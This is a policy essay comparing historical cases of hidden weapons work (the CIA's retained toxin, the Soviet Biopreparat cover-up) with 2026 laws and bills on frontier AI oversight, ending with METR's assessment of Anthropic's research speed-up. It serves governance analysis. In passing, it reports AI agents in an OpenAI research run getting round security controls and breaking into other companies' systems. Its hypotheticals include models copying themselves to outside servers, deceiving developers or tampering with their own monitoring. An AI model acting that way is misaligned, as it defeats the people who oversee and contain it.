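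Secrecy between units made the mistake easy to miss. At any one time only two or three CIA officers had clearance for the Fort Detrick project. They used a cover name when they dealt with the army, and Defense Department investigators later had trouble working out who belonged to which organisation. Helms did not tell the White House group studying biological weapons about the CIA's stock, because he would not normally have shared a secret activity with such a group. He did not recall telling Nixon either. Nixon may therefore have ordered the stockpile destroyed without knowing about the CIA's part of it.

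The army's own inventories also had gaps. In January 1970 the Defense Department told the Fort Detrick laboratories to list their biological agents, and only later added toxins. The unit that held the CIA's stockpile left it off the list it submitted on 13 January, as Gordon noted in his draft. The toxin was also missing from the toxin inventory of 17 February. A Defense Department witness suggested to the Church Committee, as one possible explanation, that the cans had already left Fort Detrick. But their labels had an inventory date of 18 February, so the toxin may still have been there and somebody may have left it out of the inventory. The witness agreed that the labels added to the confusion.

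At the CIA, the cans went into a freezer in a locked storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet, and nobody logged them in. About 15 people had access to the room over the years, and Gordon never inventoried it. Nobody at the CIA could explain the instruction on the cans, "Do not use unless directed by P600".

Helms's own testimony suggests that the division of the CIA into sealed compartments was at fault, although he denied this to the senators and said that "human communication" might be to blame. Gordon did not see the clearest version of the order partly because it was secret, and the officials who might have asked about the CIA's stock did not know it existed. The CIA had also vetted and cleared everyone involved, but such vetting does not reveal whether a loyal chemist will throw away a rare poison.

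In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told employees to report any past activity that might be improper, and Colby repeated the request several times. Nobody mentioned Fort Detrick until late April 1975, when an officer who had not worked directly on the project raised it. A 1963 report by the agency's inspector general had described the work, but colleagues at first played it down, and Stevens admitted that he had let this delay him.

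Staff who remembered the project thought the army had destroyed everything, but they could not find a record of it. According to a declassified CIA account, officials searched the storerooms hoping to confirm the destruction, but on 20 May they found the toxin. Colby's staff told the White House, and the Senate committee learned the details in June. At least one of the people responsible still worked for the agency in September, and Colby had not yet decided whether to discipline anyone.

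Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that Helms called the affair "an aberration". He may have been right that subordinates rarely disobeyed him, but he could not have known, because he relied on those same subordinates to tell him.

### A civilian front for Soviet weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, two months before the CIA found its toxin. The Soviet Union, which helped draft the convention, had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and could previously argue that this was legal. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that Soviet leaders read the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first, not as a ban on having them.

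Soviet leaders signed the convention while starting a massive expansion of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some of them assumed the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The poison in the CIA's storeroom would not have reassured them, although it was trivial compared with what they were building.

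Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which Leonid Brezhnev's government created in the mid-1970s. To outsiders it looked like a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and other medical products, and it did make some. But several thousand of its scientists and technicians worked secretly on potential weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases (Wright 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). It also had a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced tons of anthrax if war came.

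The front was convincing because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Managers gave many employees a cover story too. They might tell junior staff that the work was ordinary medical research, and tell those who knew a little more that it was a defence against American weapons. Only people with a higher clearance knew the full purpose. Employees had to know that purpose to object to it, and the few who knew it had usually built their careers on the work.

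The people at the top knew more, but they were not an independent check. A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military laboratories. The Military-Industrial Commission, which the University of Maryland (2013) lists as the body responsible for oversight, was above both the directorate and Biopreparat. Its job was to make sure the arms industry delivered what the leadership had ordered, so a scientist who reported a treaty violation to it would have been reporting that the industry was carrying out its orders.

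### The release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The victims' neighbourhood lay just downwind of a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which can cause anthrax, and the KGB took away hospital records. Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat deputy director who later moved to America and took the name Ken Alibek, was not there but wrote down what colleagues had told him. They said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that a supervisor had failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

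American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory and raised the matter in 1980. Because the convention has no inspectors, they had no right to send anyone to look. Their main remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Negotiators had accepted this arrangement partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections and partly because many Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value.

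Without access, even well-informed outsiders could be mistaken. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the tainted-meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and a team of researchers went to Sverdlovsk, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line. This was very strong evidence of an airborne release, reported 15 years after the outbreak.

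### Pasechnik's defection and the cover-up

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes. In October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He told British intelligence about the size of the network and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Until then, Western governments had been suspicious of Biopreparat but knew little about what happened inside it. Only a senior insider could describe the whole programme to them, because its internal secrecy kept technicians from knowing more than one part.

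Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet papers to show that officials discussed how to answer questions about the Sverdlovsk accident in December 1989 and decided to keep blaming natural causes. The following month Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, sent 15 people a draft decision that proposed telling the West the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

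Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected within days. He insisted that there had been no accident at the military site and argued that an exchange would contradict all the government's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Karpov withdrew the passage the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two staff members of the Communist Party's Central Committee complained that he had "no right to disclose" such information even to the people on his list. One ministry was now using secrecy rules intended to keep foreigners out to silence another. Historians know about the argument because one of the two complainants, Vitaly Katayev, kept copies of the papers.

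On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme. James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised it with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, three days later, and President Bush discussed it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in June. At the end of July officials met in the office of Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, to write Shevardnadze's reply. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to the episode and added that lying is "always unproductive".

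### What Gorbachev knew

It is not clear how much Gorbachev knew about the programme in his first five years as leader, from 1985 to 1990. Alibek wrote that Gorbachev had approved an ambitious plan for it in the mid-1980s, but no such document appears to be public. The earliest firm evidence of his knowledge in Katayev's papers is a letter Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev, at Gorbachev's request, on 15 May 1990, the day after the ambassadors' protest. Hoffman describes the letter as a very selective account of the programme's history, and as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president.

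The letter indicates that Zaikov did not brief Gorbachev fully and honestly, so Gorbachev may have underestimated what his scientists were still doing. But from that day he had a written admission that there was something to explain, and Washington and London had told him that it was large. He could have sent people he trusted to look at the laboratories. Instead, his government continued to deny everything, and the cover-up reached the defence minister, the foreign minister and the Politburo. If Gorbachev was partly misled, it was by other leaders of the state rather than by a branch chief.

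After negotiations, British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Managers had spent months preparing, had cleaned up the sites and kept the visitors out of some rooms, but the experts left more suspicious than they had arrived. David Kelly, a British scientist on the tour, recounted that a junior researcher at an institute in Siberia said the staff worked with smallpox, and that his superiors then denied it. The visits did not prove how large the programme was.

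### Yeltsin's decree

Boris Yeltsin became president of an independent Russia in December 1991 and soon admitted what his predecessors had denied. On 11 April 1992 he decreed an end to offensive research and the closure of testing facilities. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak, which occurred when he was the Communist Party's chief in the region.

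*Soviet biological weapons program* quotes Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose 2012 book is the fullest history of the programme, as concluding that Yeltsin's decree was "not obeyed". Part of the reason may be whom Yeltsin put in charge. Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, headed the committee that was to oversee the dismantling, and the general who had run the military's biological laboratories was a deputy. Yeltsin needed people who knew where everything was, but these men also had to report on their own conduct.

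How much of the Soviet biological weapons programme survived is disputed. Biopreparat lost most of its money and many of its scientists in the 1990s. Its factory in Kazakhstan was outside Russia once the Soviet Union broke up, so the Americans were able to help dismantle it. The military laboratories are the main worry. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to biological sites, but the talks stalled before Western experts could enter the military ones. Since 2021 the US government has stated that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies it, and there is too little public evidence to settle the matter.

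### Defiance from below and breach from above

Gordon and his colleagues kept a stockpile that the president had ordered destroyed, and their superiors would have stopped them if they had known. Ordinary management could have prevented this. Helms could have sent a written order naming the materials and required each branch chief to sign a statement that none remained. Someone outside the technical division who was cleared for all its projects could then have checked the storerooms against Fort Detrick's records. Gordon said he would have searched the storeroom if he had received an order, and would have reported the stockpile if Helms had asked for a list.

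Helms warned that a secret service would come to "a resounding halt" if it had to put everything in writing. That is a fair point about daily operations, but an order to destroy poisons is rare and short, and he conceded that with hindsight he would have written one. Congress went further, and in 1976 the Senate set up a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies, so that someone outside the executive branch could ask about such orders.

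Written orders, careful inventories and an internal hotline would not have restrained the Soviet leadership. The orders and inventories would have made Biopreparat more efficient. The hotline would have delivered Pasechnik's complaint to the people who employed him to break the treaty, and the country had no independent parliament, court or newspaper that could have taken it up. When the leaders themselves are responsible, the check has to come from people they do not control, such as foreign inspectors, and from insiders who can reach those people safely.

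In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss determined cheats and expose secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The first objection is strong for a small stockpile like the CIA's toxin, since no foreign team would have found two cans in a locked storeroom. It is weaker for a programme with thousands of staff and factories the size of Stepnogorsk, as the visits of 1991 suggest.

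Soviet scientists who made weapons were following orders until Yeltsin's decree in 1992, and anyone who carried on afterwards was defying the decree. Yeltsin then needed a list of the stocks and someone independent to check it, both of which Helms had lacked. British and American inspectors could have done some of the checking, but Yeltsin's generals did not let them into the military laboratories.

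## Laws and bills on advanced AI development

President Nixon could order the CIA's poison destroyed because the government owned it. Private companies own the most advanced AI models and fund their research with money from investors and customers, so a government that wants to restrain these companies generally needs a law. By December 2026, Congress had not passed one for frontier AI, though its members had proposed several bills. Three American states and the European Union had passed such laws.

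The laws apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A company may use a new model internally for months before announcing it, though much of the public debate is about released models. Internal deployment can also be risky, because engineers may give the model access to the company's own code and computers, and a model that escapes their control can do damage even if the company never sells it.

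### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ operations. These numerical thresholds are a much firmer test than "reasonably anticipated", because two people with the same records should get the same answer.

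However, only the company has those records, and computing power is a rough guide to danger. A start-up that spent billions of investors' dollars and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. The founders of the company Safe Superintelligence said in 2024 that they planned to release no product before superintelligence.

SB 53 requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, including risks from internal deployment. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its own assessments of risks from internal deployment every three months, unless the company and the office agree on another schedule. The law does not give state officials the right to enter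 the company's building or test its models.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, the developer might not have to tell the state, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

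SB 53's whistleblower rules do more to check senior insiders. Developers may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department might notice a problem first but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

Nobody can use SB 53 to block a project in advance. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

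The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. From 1 January 2027, the amended act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

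DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. But the company writes those promises itself, and SB 53 allows it to weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

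### The European AI Act and its research exemption

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even if the developer has not notified it.

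The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, request access to source code and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American state laws gives officials comparable powers.

The main doubt is whether the powers cover a model before it goes on sale, because the Act exempts research, testing and development activity until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption lets scientists experiment without a regulator's permission, but it also covers the stage at which frontier developers do some of their riskiest work.

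The exemption became a pressing issue after an accident in 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running in research got round security controls and broke into others' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) called the scale and sophistication of the incident shocking. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act exempted such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

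The companies' lawyers can cite the plain words of the exemption if the agents were part of a test and nobody had yet sold the model. The Commission could reply that the Act also requires developers of high-risk general-purpose models to assess dangers arising from "development", and that this requirement would have little effect if development were always exempt.

Another clause says the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Although the agents reached the real world, this clause gives the Commission only limited support, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use, and the escape was not a planned trial. A European court may have to settle the matter.

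### Federal control by executive order

A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mills reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

The White House has had more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes "ad hoc governance" in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export-control directives. That June, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that two of its models needed export licences, according to Mills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until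 the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

Like the 2024 pathogen policy, this approach could end with a new president's signature. It also depends heavily on the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

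In July, the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text shows how such a system could work, though some details may have changed.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, so it spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, more than 200 times CAISI's budget. An under secretary of commerce would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is odd because better algorithms let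 companies train equally capable models with less computing power.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers would also hire a government-licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier could examine unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. At least twice a year, it would send its findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite them first. This would give the regulator a more direct source of information than NIH had in Wuhan.

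The ordinary auditor would have a harder job, because a developer could forbid note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. It is also somewhat unclear what the government would receive. Under one provision it would get a redacted copy of the audit report, but under another it would get an unredacted copy of anything the developer blacks out before publication.

The bill covers internal deployment. Developers would have to decide under their frameworks whether a model was safe enough to use in-house, and send the regulator a summary of the risks every three months unless they agreed on a different schedule. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control or theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. However, the bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers only the public report that accompanies a release. If a company lied in an internal-use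 summary, prosecutors would have to rely on the general law against deceiving a federal agency.

Verifiers would apply a lenient safety standard, under which risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company could cite the diseases it hopes to cure to justify considerable danger, and it would supply much of the evidence for both the benefits and the risks.

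According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports this division of labour, the Commerce Department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For other violations of the reporting rules, a company could owe up to $1 million a day. The June draft had the same daily rate, which IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts with the state laws, which cap the total penalty at $1 million to $3 million.

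Outsiders would learn little from the verifiers because, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the July bill exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests. Such requests first exposed some of David Morens's correspondence with EcoHealth. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. If a research director misled the verifier, a junior colleague who knew the truth would have no official way to report it under the Act.

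### Stricter proposals

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verifiers. A release licence gives the regulator much more power than a reporting duty because the company has to wait for an answer. But it would not by itself stop a company from using a model in-house.

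The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended things their models did to third parties.

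Hashim and colleagues consider the most important part of the draft to be its provisions on AI that speeds up AI research. CAISI could require a company to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what it puts into developing its models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could therefore forbid a company from fully automating its research. No earlier federal bill had addressed this directly.

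The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, evaluators might not arrive until January 2029. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they released the outline. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

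These are the main differences in how the laws and bills would work:

| Law or bill | What an outsider could inspect | Who could stop the work | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Published frameworks; company records, for auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody in advance | Risk summaries in California |
| EU AI Act | Documents, the model and its source code | European Commission | Disputed |
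| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Company records and systems, through auditors and verifiers | Commerce Department, in an imminent catastrophe | Assessed, without prior approval |
| MONITOR Act | Models, through private verifiers | Regulator, by refusing a release | Outside the release licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models, through evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary | Tested beforehand |

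Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban removes officials' discretion to grant exceptions, but somebody must still test models for the forbidden traits, and the developer would usually know about them first. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

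Other bills deal with parts of the problem. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes one that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Another would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new rules on containing models.

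None of the bills in Congress is close to becoming law. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. California may move sooner. On 7 December its lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

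### What replaces grants and pathogen lists

Funding conditions give American officials little leverage over a company with billions of dollars in private capital. The False Claims Act could make a lie on a pathogen attestation very expensive, but it would help against such a company only if the company had misled the government to obtain public money, for instance under a contract.

AI policy also has no close equivalent of the select agent programme, which includes inspections and FBI checks. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but mainly to identify their owners, offices and contacts. A company that operated without registering would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is roughly 1% of the least a large developer could be spending on AI.

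Governments could also require chip makers and cloud-computing firms to report their largest customers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from few manufacturers. A data centre large enough to hold them needs a great deal of electricity and is much harder to hide than a laboratory freezer. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in late 2024 would have put frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing under a single safety office.

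Suppliers and electricity companies would file the reports about computing power, so officials could learn of a large project even if its director had not disclosed it. But they would not learn how the chips were being used, because the same machines can answer customers' questions and train a new model on the same day.

The EU controls access to its market, so it can restrain an American company that wants European customers, even if the company's laboratories are in California. This gives the EU little power over a model the company does not plan to sell.

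### An unreleased model that does AI research

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a new model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The research director thinks the model could speed up the company's own work. Thousands of copies start designing experiments and writing the training code for the next model. The company has not set a public release date and regards this work as ordinary development.

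The company is clearly large enough for the heavier duties in California's SB 53. Its framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and within three months it should send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of them. The research director might honestly conclude that the risk is low, and the state could not send anyone to check. The company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. If the model tampered with its own monitoring in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it. The research director's team would probably decide whether the event met that description, and the work could continue in the meantime.

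In Europe the company's lawyers would rely on the research exemption. They could add that all the computers and staff were in California, so nobody had put the model into service in the EU. The Commission might answer that the new model was helping to build products for European customers. Under one of the Act's recitals, which are introductory passages that guide its interpretation, using a model for "purely internal processes" does not count as marketing it if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether research for the next product is essential in this sense. The Commission would have a much stronger case once the company began selling the model in Europe, but by then the company might have been using it for research for a year.

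Under the SAFE draft, the research director would have to let government evaluators test the model before the company started using it. If the evaluators were worried, CAISI could limit how quickly the company's capabilities grew or require people to approve important experiments. The commerce secretary could order a halt in an emergency.

Even then, somebody would have to decide when internal deployment began. Engineers often try out a model while still training it, and the research director could describe the first few hundred copies as a test. The evaluators would need to monitor the computers instead of waiting for the company to announce a deployment. A limit on "capabilities" would also be hard to enforce, because people disagree about how to measure them and the company would know the model best. A cap on computing power would be cruder but easier to check.

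### Costs, rivals and captured inspectors

Critics of stronger rules worry about delay as well as paperwork. A company might have to postpone a useful medical or security tool because the regulator had too few staff to test it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point, that pre-release checks under a federal plan OpenAI proposed would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. Without more money, the government would have to choose between delaying safe releases and letting companies proceed unchecked.

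Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds largely address this concern, although a fast-growing start-up could become a "large" developer with 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Companies also dislike following different rules in each state. Congress could solve that by overriding state laws, but many safety advocates will accept this only if the federal law is strong. In September 2026 a coalition urged senators, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

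The concern about foreign rivals is more serious. If Chinese models really are only 90 days behind American ones, a 60-day delay in American research would use up two thirds of the lead, because Chinese developers would not face the same inspections. This is a better argument against the SAFE draft, which could slow research itself, than against the MONITOR Act, under which a company waiting for a release licence could keep improving its model in-house.

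People who work on frontier AI also disagree about whether speed is worth the risk. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If Chinese developers joined such an effort, American companies would lose less by slowing down.

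Inspectors can also become too sympathetic to the companies they inspect. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and many of those have worked for a developer or would like to. An evaluator who works in a company's offices will get to know its engineers, hear their side of disagreements and perhaps hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. CAISI could do the same and make departing evaluators wait before joining a developer.

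Private verifiers have a more direct conflict of interest, because the developer would choose and pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to prove their independence to get a licence, and could lose it if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But a verifier known to be strict might attract few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier companies, and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Having the regulator assign a verifier to each company would also reduce the conflict.

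Companies can influence the rules as well as the inspectors. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Such lobbying is lawful, and Anthropic knows things about its models that Congress needs to hear. Lawmakers also need advice from experts who would not have to obey the resulting law.

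### National security and government-run projects

A regulator with the power to block a model could abuse it. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and so might press the secretary to delay a critic's model, approve a friend's, or demand changes to what a model said about politics. The government could also use evaluators inside every leading company to learn a good deal about capabilities that nobody else had. The companies still need oversight, but these dangers are a reason to write the safety standards into public rules, require reasons for every refusal and give developers a quick appeal to a court. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised both due process and strong oversight when it announced the SAFE outline.

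Most of the laws and bills were written to restrain companies and are easier on governments. The EU Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The July FRONTIER text excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk". The bill also lets a developer delay its public report on a model that it has supplied confidentially for security reasons, as long as the regulator gets the report immediately. Some secrecy is justified, since a public description of a military system might help an enemy. But an official who wanted to avoid scrutiny could ask a company to do the work under a secret contract.

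The government might also build frontier models itself. In 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have asked officials for ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A single public project could reduce the commercial pressure to hurry, and it might guard its models better than several competing companies. But it would also put the developer and the regulator under the same president.

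The FRONTIER Act applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might not include a government laboratory. Congress could address this by sending independent evaluators into government projects and letting them report to members with security clearances. Without such evaluators, a president who ordered a project to stop might have to take its director's word that it had stopped, as Richard Helms took the word of his subordinates at the CIA.

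## What outsiders can learn about work inside AI companies

In 2026, outsiders mostly saw what AI companies' leaders chose to show them. Anthropic let an outside group study its research for eleven weeks, then removed most of the best evidence from the group's report. OpenAI described accidents involving its AI agents, sometimes months after they happened. Several employees also spoke out, but they could give the public little evidence. If Congress passed one of the stricter bills, outsiders would have a legal right to examine work inside the companies.

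### METR's access to Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic invited it to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much AI was contributing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

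The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule out that reading. Outsiders could not have found this without the company's help.

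METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were given different tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The estimate depends partly on how METR chose to analyse the data. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The finding covers only "well specified tasks", which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid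 slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

Outsiders can work out a little more from the published figures. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if better methods alone doubled the pace of progress, the methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers'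 time and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers does not change, researchers' output must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve, which is close to her figure, but her estimate depends on a very simple model and theirs is based on employees' impressions.

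### The redactions

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

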